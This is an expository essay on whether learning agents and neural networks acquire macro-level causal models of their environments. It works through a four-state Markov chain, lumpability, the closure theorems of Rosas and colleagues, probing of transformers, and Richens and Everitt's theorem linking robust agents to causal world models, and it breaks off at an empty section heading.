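# Do learning agents acquire macro-level causal models of their environments?

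## Micro-level and macro-level descriptions, and what a learned model of either would be

A physicist can describe the gas in a sealed flask in two ways. The micro-level description gives the position and velocity of every molecule, and a litre of ordinary air holds more than 10²² of them. The macro-level description gives a few quantities, chiefly temperature, pressure and volume, which are determined by the micro-level description. Temperature, for example, reflects the molecules' average kinetic energy. An enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same temperature and pressure. A map that sends many micro-level states to one macro-level state is called a coarse-graining. This one is valuable because the macro-level quantities follow laws of their own. When the sealed flask is heated, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, whatever any single molecule does.

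Animals, people and artificial neural networks learn about environments too detailed to track in full. Do they learn causal models in coarse variables, similar to the gas laws?

Current research offers four answers. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* hypothesises that agents dealing with systems that have macro-level structure naturally learn abstractions aligned with it, and describes its evidence as preliminary. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A third, sceptical answer is that networks learn a collection of rules of thumb that work on data like their training data and don't derive from a coherent model. The fourth is that whether a macro-level has causal power of its own depends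 on the measure a researcher applies, so there may be no fact, independent of the measure, about which level an agent ought to have learned.

### A chain with four states

We can define the terms exactly using a toy system with four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. States a1 and a2 form block A, and b1 and b2 form block B. At each step, the system stays in its current block with probability 0.9 and moves to the other with probability 0.1. Within the resulting block, it is equally likely to land on either state. The probability of going from a1 to a1 again is therefore half of 0.9, or 0.45.

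| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| b1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| b2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

This is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose an observer records only the block. The chance of crossing into B is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 from either a1 or a2. So if the observer knows that the chain is in A, learning which of the two states it occupies, or which blocks it visited before, would not help predict the next block. The same holds for B. The blocks therefore form a two-state Markov chain themselves, with a 0.9 chance of staying in the same block and a 0.1 chance of switching.

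A Markov chain is lumpable under a coarse-graining if it stays Markov afterwards. As in the test just applied, for any two blocks, every state in the starting block must have the same total probability of jumping into the target block. Most groupings fail this test. If a1 forms one block and the other three states form a second, the chance of jumping to a1 is 0.45 from a2 but 0.05 from b1. Unlike someone who sees the exact state, an observer who knows only that the chain is in the second block therefore needs its history to predict the next jump. Just after the chain leaves a1, it is probably in a2, and the chance of an immediate return is about 0.38. After a long absence, the chance of returning on the next jump falls towards 0.09.

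In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare a macro-level with its own laws to a computer program. When a machine runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call such a macro-level closed, meaning roughly that its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro-level past does. They also distinguish strong lumpability, which depends only on the transition probabilities, from weak lumpability, which holds only for particular starting conditions. Blocks A and B meet the condition for strong lumpability.

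A grouping can be lumpable without producing an interesting macro-level, though. If we group a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, the chance of landing in each group is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 from every state. This grouping is therefore lumpable too, but the resulting macro-level process is just a series of fair coin flips.

Mutual information quantifies the difference. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two variables is the uncertainty about one minus the uncertainty that remains once the other is known, or I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Over a long run, the four-state chain spends half its time in each block, so the uncertainty about the next block is 1 bit if nothing is known about the current state. Given the current block, the two possible next blocks have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1,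 which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The current block therefore carries 0.531 bits of information about the next, compared with zero for the coin-like grouping.

The same calculation for the full description starts from 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the current state leaves 1.469 bits, so the current state again provides 0.531 bits of information about the next one. All of that information comes from knowing which block the current state is in.

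### Hidden states and beliefs

Agents rarely see the state of their environment directly. In a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and the observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that cycles through three hidden states. The first emits 0, the second emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 at random, so the output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random.

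An observer who knows these rules still has to infer where in the cycle the process is. Before any symbol arrives, each hidden state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The 0-state never emits a 1, the 1-state always does, and the random state does half the time, so the 1-state is twice as likely as the random state to have emitted it. The 1-state leads to the random state, and the random state leads to the 0-state, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to the random state and 1/3 to the 0-state. If the second symbol is also a 1, only the random state can have emitted it, so the process must be back at the 0-state.

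Such a probability distribution over hidden states, given what the observer has seen, is a belief state. In general the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the current belief written as a row of probabilities, **1** is a column of ones, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting symbol x. The denominator only rescales the result so that it sums to one.

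A belief state holds more than a forecast of the next symbol, because two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol and different ones for later symbols. Before any observation, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is one half. After the sequence 0, 1 it is also one half, because the next symbol is the random one, but the symbol after that is now certain to be a 0.

Shai and colleagues point out that to predict a hidden process, an agent must learn its rules and then infer its current state from the symbols so far. Either inference can be fine or coarse. If the agent saw only noisy symbols from the four-state chain, and not the states themselves, it could keep a belief over all four states, which takes three independent numbers, or over the two blocks, which takes one.

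### Watching and intervening

Everything so far concerns prediction, but a causal model has to support more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days but can't tell which. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and her chance of a migraine by the same amount. Bananas do not cause migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days, so eating one is strong evidence that she will have a migraine. But if someone else decides by a coin toss whether she eats one, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. In the standard notation, P(migraine | banana) is about 0.65 and P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26, where "do" marks an intervention, in which something outside the system sets the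 variable and overrides its usual causes. A learner that had only Cheryl's record of bananas and migraines could predict her migraines well and still wrongly advise her to avoid bananas to prevent them.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable that has causes within the model, in which the right-hand side lists those causes. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill:

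- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with Flame = 1. The meat is then rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changes pass only from causes to effects. Someone who only saw a low flame would also infer something about the gas.

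A table of transition probabilities is causal only if the probabilities would stay the same when something forces the chain into a given state. Assume they would. Then "put the chain in A" has a well-defined effect on later blocks, because forcing the chain into a1 has the same consequences for them as forcing it into a2. But the effect of "put the chain anywhere but a1" is ambiguous, because it depends on whether the chain ends up in a2 or in B. Causal abstraction builds on this contrast. It is a relation between two causal models in which interventions on the simpler one match interventions on the detailed one.

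The variables an agent can intervene on are mostly macro-level. Rosas and colleagues observe that one can hardly intervene on the momentum of a particular molecule in a glass of water, but can easily warm the whole glass.

### A model inside a network

A neural network that has learned either description is usually said to have a "world model". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) reports that researchers use it for simulators, next-observation predictors and the implicit knowledge in a large generative model, among other things. This section uses the term in a broad sense, to mean an internal structure from which an agent's predictions of its environment can be derived.

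According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world model need only represent what suffices for useful prediction and control. This does not fix the level of detail, so a four-row table and a two-row table would both be world models of the toy chain. It also does not require the model to be causal. *A Unifying Perspective* cites Dreamer, a system that learns compact internal states and plans with imagined futures, and notes that those states need not have an explicit causal interpretation. A macro-level causal model must be coarse and must also correctly predict the effects of interventions, and evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the other.

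Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can test. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the candidate model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. A camera turns the room into input, and the first part of the network turns the input into activations, the numbers that its units take on. The network contains the model if a simple function of the activations gives the same position on the floor plan as a simple description of the room itself would. The definition requires simplicity because a complicated enough function could extract nearly anything. Li and colleagues define only what it means to represent the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work, so a network could meet their definition without having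 a causal model of its environment.

Many of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or, in work on artificial processes, single symbols) and usually outputs probabilities for the next one. At each position in the sequence it maintains a long list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The residual stream starts as the token's initial encoding, and each layer takes it as input and adds its result to it. The layers have no other channel between them, so if a later layer depends on something an early layer computed about the chain's current block, that information has to be in the residual stream in between.

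Researchers look for a variable in a network's activations by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the activations. Shai and colleagues use linear regression. They feed the transformer many sequences, calculate the correct belief state b for each, record the activations a, and find the matrix W and constant c that bring Wa + c closest to b. To look for the block of the toy chain, one would fit the same kind of map with the block as its target.

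### Four questions about one network

People who claim that a network has learned the macro-level of its environment can conflate whether the environment has a macro-level with laws of its own, whether the network represents it, and whether the network uses that representation. People also confuse these questions with whether the network's own activity has macro-level structure.

Whether the environment has such a macro-level depends only on its dynamics, not on facts about any network. We can answer this question for the toy chain from its transition table, but nobody has that table for a real environment, so there it may be the hardest of the four questions to answer.

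The toy chain shows why a probe that recovers the block can show very little about whether a network represents it. Suppose a transformer receives the states as lists of four digits, with a1 as 1000, a2 as 0100, and so on. The first two digits add up to 1 whenever the chain is in A, so a linear probe could read the block off the raw input without the network. The block can also be read off the output. If the network gives correct probabilities for the next state, those for a1 and a2 add up to 0.9 when the chain is in A and to 0.1 when it is in B.

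Li and colleagues exclude both cases by calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the output. (Complex-systems researchers use "emergent" in a different sense.) The input condition is stricter than it sounds. Under mild assumptions, a long enough window of single-number measurements of a dynamical system already contains a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so finding such a copy inside a network is weak evidence that training produced it.

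One remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) does this with transformers and hidden Markov models, and reports that in its easy setting the untrained transformer shows nearly the same transition structure as the trained one.

A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the representation it reads. Suppose the activations fall into two parts, and the block is readable from one part while the later layers compute the output entirely from the other. To rule this out, an experimenter has to intervene on the network, much as the coin toss intervened on Cheryl's breakfast. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the activity of a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the experimenters held that unit at zero and positive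 text when they held it at one. So the network used the unit, though only in part, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics in this way. If they are right, whether a network uses its model will often be a matter of degree.

When the question is about the network's own activity, the network is the complex system and its units take the place of the molecules. *Invariance before structure* (2026), for example, studies a network in which 500 units with fixed random connections feed a trainable layer of ten dimensions. The macro variables are the three directions in which that layer's activity varies most. The score is Ψ (psi), the information a macro variable carries about its own future minus the sum of what each micro variable carries about that future. Causal emergence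 is the condition in which a macro level scores higher than the micro level on some such measure. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) measures it in agents that learn from reward. Causal emergence predicted the agents' final reward better than standard measures such as entropy did, though the authors say they cannot tell whether it drives the learning.

A network can score high on this kind of measure without representing anything about its environment. For example, a large group of its units could rise and fall together in a steady rhythm unrelated to A and B. Conversely, a network that represents the environment's macro-level and uses it may not score above zero. Suppose it stores the current block in one unit and bases every prediction on that unit. If the stored block is also the macro variable under test, Ψ cannot exceed zero, because that one unit already carries all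 0.531 bits about the next block and the subtraction leaves nothing.

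## The case that learners come to model the macro-level

The view that learners end up with macro-level models rests on the claim that some coarse descriptions of an environment take few resources to store, are enough to predict their own future states, and are useful for action. A learner with limited resources therefore has good reason to find them. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* supplies the first and last steps of the argument below, and Rosas and colleagues supply the middle three.

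1. The environment is too complex for an agent to model in full detail. This is a premise, though few people would dispute it.
2. Some coarse-grainings of the environment obey laws of their own. Rosas and colleagues prove this for several model systems. Whether a particular real environment has such a coarse-graining is an empirical question.
3. A model of such a macro-level costs less than a model of the micro-level and predicts the macro-level's future equally well. The equal prediction follows from the definition of a closed macro-level. The saving depends on the system, but can be enormous.
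4. An agent can control macro-level variables cheaply. It is a theorem that setting the variables of a closed macro-level gives as much control over their future as any micro-level intervention could. That it also takes less effort is a plausible claim about physics, which nobody has proved in general.
5. Learning should therefore settle on macro-level models. This is a conjecture, and none of the theorems behind the earlier steps concerns learning.

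Steps 2 to 4 depend on what it means for a macro-level to have its own laws. Rosas and colleagues define this using an older theory of prediction.

### Causal states and the cost of prediction

The physicist James Crutchfield and his collaborators, among them Cosma Shalizi, have developed that theory, called computational mechanics, since 1989. Its aim is to find, from a record of observations, the smallest model that predicts the record as well as any model could. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

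x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

One simple process repeats the cycle 0, 1, random symbol. An observer can work out the current position in the cycle from almost any long history, and nothing else about the history helps predict the next symbols, so the histories fall into three causal states. An ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them while producing each symbol.

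Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* summarises the main results about causal states. These states keep all the information the past holds about the future, and any other grouping of histories that does so is at least as fine. The causal states also form a Markov chain, even when the observations do not. Their entropy is the process's statistical complexity, which is how much information about the past a perfect predictor has to store.

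In the four-state chain, a1 and a2 have identical rows in the transition table, so they belong to one causal state, and b1 and b2 belong to another. A perfect predictor of the full four-state record therefore needs to store only the current block, which takes 1 bit.

In the grouping that failed the lumpability test, an observer records only whether the chain is in a1. The chance of a return keeps falling as the absence lengthens, so each length of absence is a separate causal state. There are infinitely many of these states, and their entropy is about 4.2 bits. The observer has discarded most of the detail but needs four times as much memory as before to predict a cruder record. Step 3 therefore holds for lumpable coarse-grainings but not for coarse-grainings in general, and Rosas and colleagues note that lumpability is the exception.

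Shalizi and Moore suggest a procedure for finding the right coarse-graining in their account of why thermodynamics uses the variables it does. People start with whatever they can measure and care about. If predicting those variables also requires their past values, people postulate further variables, build instruments to measure them, and stop once the enlarged set is Markov. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but anyone who measures its present magnetisation can ignore that history. Similarly, if the observer of a1 also records the block, the infinitely many causal states are replaced by a memoryless process with the three values a1, a2 and B.

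Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are both subjective and objective, because the observer chooses where to start but the system's dynamics determine which refinements will work. Their procedure also comes close to describing learning, in which the learner moves towards better variables when its predictions fail.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues associate two machines with a macro-level process Z computed from a micro-level process X. The ε-machine of Z sorts Z's histories by what they imply for Z's future. The υ-machine (upsilon-machine) sorts X's histories by what they imply for Z's future, so it contains exactly the micro-level distinctions that matter for the macro-level. For the observer of a1, the υ-machine has only two states, A and B, because the chance of visiting a1 next depends only on the block. But that observer can't see the block and has to estimate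 it from an ever longer memory.

Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which Z can be self-contained:

- Informational closure means that Z's past carries as much information about Z's future as the full micro-level past does, or I(Z past; Z future) = I(X past; Z future).
- Causal closure means that the ε-machine and the υ-machine of Z match state for state. Every micro-level distinction that matters for Z's future is then visible in Z itself.
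- Computational closure means that each causal state of Z is a group of causal states of X. A modeller then gets the same machine by coarse-graining the data and building a model of the result as by building the detailed model and coarse-graining that.

Theorem 1 establishes that informational closure and causal closure are equivalent, although informational closure looks weaker because it requires two quantities to be equal and not two machines to have the same structure. If the machines match, they carry the same information about Z's future. For the other direction, suppose that Z's own past predicts Z's future as well as the micro-level past does. Z's causal states then lose no information about Z's future. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of micro-level histories that loses none of this information, so each causal state of Z must fit inside a single υ-machine state. But Z's causal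 states are also as coarse as they can be without losing it, so the two sets of states must correspond one-to-one.

The theorem lets a researcher test for causal closure by measuring information. It also means that "causal" closure, in this sense, is a fact about prediction. Rosas and colleagues write that such closure gives counterfactual guarantees only if the system is fully observed, or equivalently if interventions leave the observed probabilities intact.

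A learner could find a closed macro-level in its observations and still be wrong about what its actions would do. Suppose Cheryl eats her bananas at breakfast and gets her migraines in the afternoon, and a learner has a complete diary of both but no potassium readings. The causal states of the diary separate banana mornings from other mornings, because bananas predict migraines even though they do not cause them. Rosas and colleagues say that with partial observation we should read causal states "in the Granger sense", as the best guess at causes that prediction alone can provide. Most agents are in the same position as this learner, predicting from partial observations.

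### A level that is not quite closed

A small change to the four-state chain separates the kinds of closure. In the new chain, a1 and b1 each leave their block with probability 0.02, and a2 and b2 each leave theirs with probability 0.18. As before, the chain is equally likely to land on either state of the block it reaches.

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
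| a2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| b1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| b2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Someone who watches only the blocks would notice no difference. Whatever path the chain took to its current block, it is equally likely to be in either state there, so its chance of leaving is the average of 0.02 and 0.18, or 0.10. The blocks therefore form the same Markov chain as before, with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next block.

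Someone who sees the exact state can predict the next block better than someone who sees only the current block. Given the exact state, the uncertainty about the next block is 0.141 bits from a1 or b1 and 0.680 bits from a2 or b2, for an average of 0.411 bits. Knowing the exact state therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.06 bits per step more than knowing the block does, and the block level is neither informationally nor causally closed.

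The block process is still computationally closed. All four rows of the table differ, so the micro-level has four causal states. The block process has two, and each combines two of the micro-level states.

By Theorem 2, causal closure implies computational closure when Z is a coarse-graining of the current state of X. Two micro-level histories that give the same predictions for X must give the same predictions for Z, because Z is computed from X. The υ-machine's states are therefore groups of micro-level causal states. When Z is causally closed, its causal states are the same as the υ-machine's, so they are also groups of micro-level causal states.

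The variant chain shows that the converse fails. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the blocks look like tosses of a fair coin although the exact state determines the next block. The restriction to the current state also matters. If Z is X delayed by one step, Z is informationally closed, but its causal state is the previous state of X, which in general cannot be worked out from the current one.

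| Chain | Grouping | States in ε-machine | States in υ-machine | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B | 2 | 2 | All three kinds |
| Original | a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 1 | 1 | All three kinds, but the process is only coin flips |
| Original | a1, everything else | Infinitely many | 2 | None |
| Variant | A, B | 2 | 4 | Computational only |

Theorem 3 connects closure to lumpability. The causal states of the micro-level process X always form a Markov chain, even if X has a long memory, so lumpability can be tested on that chain. Under some technical conditions, strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states give causally closed levels, while weakly lumpable groupings are guaranteed only to give computationally closed levels. In the variant, grouping by block is weakly lumpable because the blocks form a Markov chain, with a 0.1 chance of switching, if both states of a block are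 equally likely at the start.

That proviso matters for an agent that intervenes. Suppose an agent has learned perfect statistics for the blocks by watching the variant, and then forces the chain into A. If its method always produces a1, the chance of leaving on the next step is 0.02, and if it always produces a2, the chance is 0.18. The agent's macro-level model gives 0.10 in both cases. The error lasts only one step, because the chain then picks a state within the block at random, but an agent that intervened at every step would repeat the error each time. If the grouping were strongly lumpable, the chance of leaving would be the same whichever state the method produced.

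Exact closure is a very strict condition. If the two leaving probabilities were 0.09 and 0.11, knowing the exact state would add less than a thousandth of a bit of predictive information per step, but the blocks would still fail the test. Real environments will rarely meet this condition, so the argument has to rely on approximately closed levels. Rosas and colleagues cite several algorithms for finding nearly lumpable groupings, but their three theorems concern the exact case.

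### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, a standard simplification of diffusion, has a macro-level that is exactly closed. A container has two connected chambers and holds n molecules. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. The micro-level description lists which chamber each molecule is in, and the macro-level description gives only the number z in the first chamber. At each step,

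- z falls by one with probability qz/n
- z rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n
- z stays the same with probability 1 − q

These probabilities depend on how many molecules are in each chamber but not on which ones. If there are 40 molecules, q is one half and z is 30, then z falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, so the gas tends to even out. The grouping reduces over a trillion micro-level states to 41 macro-level states, and it is strongly lumpable and therefore closed in all three senses.

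The example also illustrates the proved part of step 4. There are about 848 million ways to put exactly 30 of the 40 molecules in the first chamber, and all have the same consequences for later values of z. An agent that cares only about z gains nothing by choosing among them. Rosas and colleagues suggest that this may be why large organisms can have so much effect on their environments, although they can only set macro-level variables.

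A macro-level can be closed and still capture only a small part of what happens in a system. Rosas and colleagues show how to split the information that a system carries from one step to the next into a part at the closed level and a remainder below it. For the gas with 40 molecules, the full state carries about 36.3 bits about the next full state, and z carries about 2.2 bits about the next z. The macro-level model is complete for that small part of the gas's behaviour, but it doesn't help an agent that cares about one particular molecule.

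The saving in step 3 is much larger in larger systems. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, so its internal energy is the only macro-level variable that can fluctuate. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Rosas and colleagues give a more practical example from simulations of refugee movements. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people in each place form a Markov chain, so a modeller can simulate those numbers exactly without tracking individuals. The computation required then depends mainly on the number of places, not the number of people.

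Shalizi and Moore also require a good macro-level to be more efficiently predictable than the micro-level. They measure this efficiency by dividing the information that the causal states carry about the future by the information needed to specify those states. The argon's energy scores 0.87 over steps of a millisecond, and its microstate scores 0.5 over steps of a nanosecond, so the macro-level is more efficiently predictable despite the longer steps. In the gas with 40 molecules, z scores about 0.60 and the full state about 0.91, so the macro-level fails their test for emergence even though it is closed. Effective information and Ψ compare levels in still other ways.

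### More than one closed level

A system can have many closed levels, including some that no learner should want. There are 15 ways to group the states of the original four-state chain, counting the full description and the grouping that puts everything together, and seven are closed. These include both groupings that pair one state from A with one from B, which produce only fair coin flips. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is always closed in this way. Nothing predicts it, so the micro-level can't predict it any better than its own past does.

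They deal with this by comparing ε-machines. A coin's ε-machine has a single state, like that of a process that never changes, so they treat the coin as computationally trivial. Levels with the same ε-machine count as one computation. By this standard, the seven closed levels of the original chain reduce to two computations, the trivial one and the one that switches between A and B. The full four-state description belongs with the second because its causal states are the blocks. The variant has no closed level between the full description and the trivial ones.

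In larger systems, the distinct computations form a lattice. Some are coarser versions of others, and for any two there is a finest computation that is coarser than both and a coarsest one that is finer than both. The micro-level's ε-machine is the finest in the lattice, and the single-state machine is the coarsest. Rosas and colleagues propose that this lattice is the best map of which computations happen at which level of a system.

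Several intermediate levels can be useful at once. One of their examples is a walker moving at random around a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, where links within a community are much stronger than links between communities. Which community the walker visits next depends only on its current one, so the communities form a closed level. Whether that next community is small or large depends only on the size of the current one, so community size forms a second closed level above the first.

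Step 5 therefore needs something to pick out a level. Shalizi and Moore think the choice depends on the question someone wants to answer. Physicists can describe a fluid by its density at every point or by its overall averages, and neither description is more objective than the other. If the same is true of learners, the environment has several closed levels, and the learner's task determines which one it needs.

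### From closed levels to learners

Biologists have looked for organisms that do their own coarse-graining. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, calls this "endogenous" coarse-graining, to distinguish it from the kind that scientists impose. Her main example is a society of macaques. The monkeys fight often, and the outcome of any one fight depends partly on passing circumstances. When a monkey has lost to another often enough to expect further losses, it starts to give that monkey a signal of subordination in peaceful moments. The signal sums up the history of fights between the two. Each monkey also seems to keep rough track of which others signal to it, which gives it an estimate of its own power, meaning how far the group agrees that it can win fights.

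Flack sees two advantages in summarising fights this way. Once a monkey has signalled, it can in principle forget the individual fights, although she adds that researchers do not yet know exactly how this works. The summaries also change much more slowly than the fights, which smooths out noise and makes them better predictors. A signal predicts that the monkey receiving it will tolerate the sender around food and other resources, and a monkey's power predicts how much, on average, it stands to lose in a social interaction. The monkeys adjust their behaviour accordingly. For example, the most powerful can break up others' fights without being challenged.

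This is evidence that some animals track coarse variables and act on them, as we would expect from steps 3 and 4, but it is weaker evidence that they track a closed macro-level. Nobody has shown that current power in a macaque group predicts future power as well as the full record of fights would. Flack expects natural coarse-grainings to be imperfect, because organisms make errors and have limited data, and she leaves open how good one has to be to be useful. The macaques also partly create the variable they track, since a monkey's power consists of what the others think of it, whereas an agent learning about the weather doesn't influence the weather.

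Flack also reports that Mehta and Schwab found an exact correspondence between one kind of deep artificial network and renormalisation, a method physicists use to coarse-grain a system in repeated stages. She notes that renormalisation works best on data with many symmetries, and that people increasingly train networks on data with few. The correspondence suggests that layered networks can coarse-grain, but it does not prove that training will lead them to do so.

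The four-state chain and the gas help to show when a network might learn the macro-level. In the original chain, only the block helps to predict the next state, so even a network scored on every micro-level detail would gain nothing by learning anything finer. In the gas, however, a network trained to predict the position of every molecule would do best by remembering where all 40 were, and the count z would be a poor substitute.

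For an environment like the gas, then, the pressure to model the macro-level has to come from the learner. It could come from a memory too small for 40 separate positions, or from a reward that depends only on z. Such a learner would have good reason to prefer a closed level to an arbitrary summary, because an arbitrary summary can require more memory and predict less, as it did for the observer of a1. But the claim that learners prefer closed levels among coarse models is weaker than step 5, and it still assumes that training can find those levels.

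## The case that capable agents must learn their environment's causal structure

An agent that keeps making good decisions however its environment changes has presumably learned something about what causes what, because a mistake about causes would eventually lead it to a bad decision. This argument does not depend on assumptions about limited memory or closed levels, and in recent years researchers have formalized it in theorems.

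Its best-known precursor is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt, citing John Wentworth, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. This is much weaker than the common reading, that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. For example, if a machine has a brake that brings it to rest in the same position from any state, a regulator that always applies the brake controls the machine perfectly, even though this constant response is hardly a model of the machine.

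### Decisions in a changing environment

Richens and Everitt describe an agent's task with a causal influence diagram. This is a causal model with chance variables that describe the environment, a decision that the agent makes, and a utility, which is a number the agent tries to maximize.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant sees whether Cheryl eats a banana at breakfast, but not whether she is potassium deficient, and then keeps or cancels her afternoon meeting. The meeting is worth 1 if she attends it in good health and 0 if she has a migraine. Cancelling is worth 0.6 either way, so the assistant should keep the meeting whenever the probability of a migraine is below 0.4. On ordinary days, that probability is about 0.65 after a banana and 0.12 otherwise, so the assistant should cancel only if she eats a banana.

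Now suppose someone starts tossing a coin to decide whether Cheryl eats a banana. This is a distributional shift, a change in the environment's probabilities. The probability of a migraine is now 0.26 with or without a banana, so the assistant should always keep the meeting, which is worth 0.74 on average. If it still cancels after she eats a banana, it gets 0.6 instead of 0.74 on half the days, an average loss of 0.07 per day. This shortfall from the best possible policy is called regret.

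The theorem concerns agents with low regret under every "local" intervention on the chance variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, reversing it or adding a constant. The agent must also have low regret under mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with known probabilities, and under shifts that hide some of its inputs. It receives a description of each shift but no training under it. Formally, the agent is a map from shifts to policies, a definition that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since adopted.

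Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect any chance variable that matters to the utility. For example, cancelling a meeting does not prevent a migraine. The second is that no single policy is best in every possible environment.

Under these assumptions, the optimal policies for all the shifts determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This includes variables like the banana, which matter only because the agent bases its decision on them. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another variable and the utility depends only on the average.

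### Reading the causes off the decisions

The proof is a procedure for an observer who knows the list of variables and the payoffs and can ask what the agent would do under any shift. Suppose the probability of a migraine when Cheryl is deficient is 0.9, and the observer wants to find this number.

The observer hides the banana from the assistant and proposes a mixture of two interventions. With probability q, the first makes Cheryl deficient, and otherwise the second prevents the migraine. The probability of a migraine is then 0.9q, so keeping the meeting is worth 1 − 0.9q. The assistant keeps the meeting when q is small and switches to cancelling at q ≈ 0.444, where 1 − 0.9q falls to 0.6, the value of cancelling.

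The observer does not know p but can find the switching point by trying different values of q, then solve 1 − 0.444p = 0.6 to get p = 0.9. Under conditions where the assistant would keep the meeting anyway, the observer mixes in a forced migraine instead.

| Condition | Mixed with | Switching point q | Recovered probability of a migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a deficiency | No migraine | 0.444 | 0.90 |
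| Prevent a deficiency | Migraine | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| Force a banana | Migraine | 0.811 | 0.26 |
| Forbid bananas | Migraine | 0.811 | 0.26 |

The deficiency changes the probability of a migraine and bananas do not, so only the deficiency is a cause of migraines. (With more variables, the procedure varies one at a time and holds the rest fixed, to separate direct causes from indirect ones.) The observer can also work out how often Cheryl is deficient, because only a rate of 20 per cent gives an overall migraine probability of 0.26. To find how the deficiency affects bananas, the observer lets the assistant see the banana again. Under a mixture, how much seeing a banana should influence the assistant depends on how likely each part of the mixture was to produce a banana.

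The assistant's decisions therefore contain the whole causal model, including the part about potassium, which it never observes.

Real agents are not optimal, but the procedure loses accuracy only gradually as regret increases. If the assistant's regret can be as high as 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.422 and q = 0.467, and the observer's estimate of p will fall between 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may omit some weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, they found that the causal structure recovered from agents with fairly high regret was still more accurate than random guessing.

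They also prove that, conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose low-regret policies under these shifts, whatever function of the variables it is maximising. Robust behaviour and a causal model are therefore equivalent in terms of information.

None of this implies that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, an agent cannot learn that model and so cannot become robust. An assistant trained only on Cheryl's diary of bananas and migraines, for example, could not become robust.

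### Goals of increasing depth

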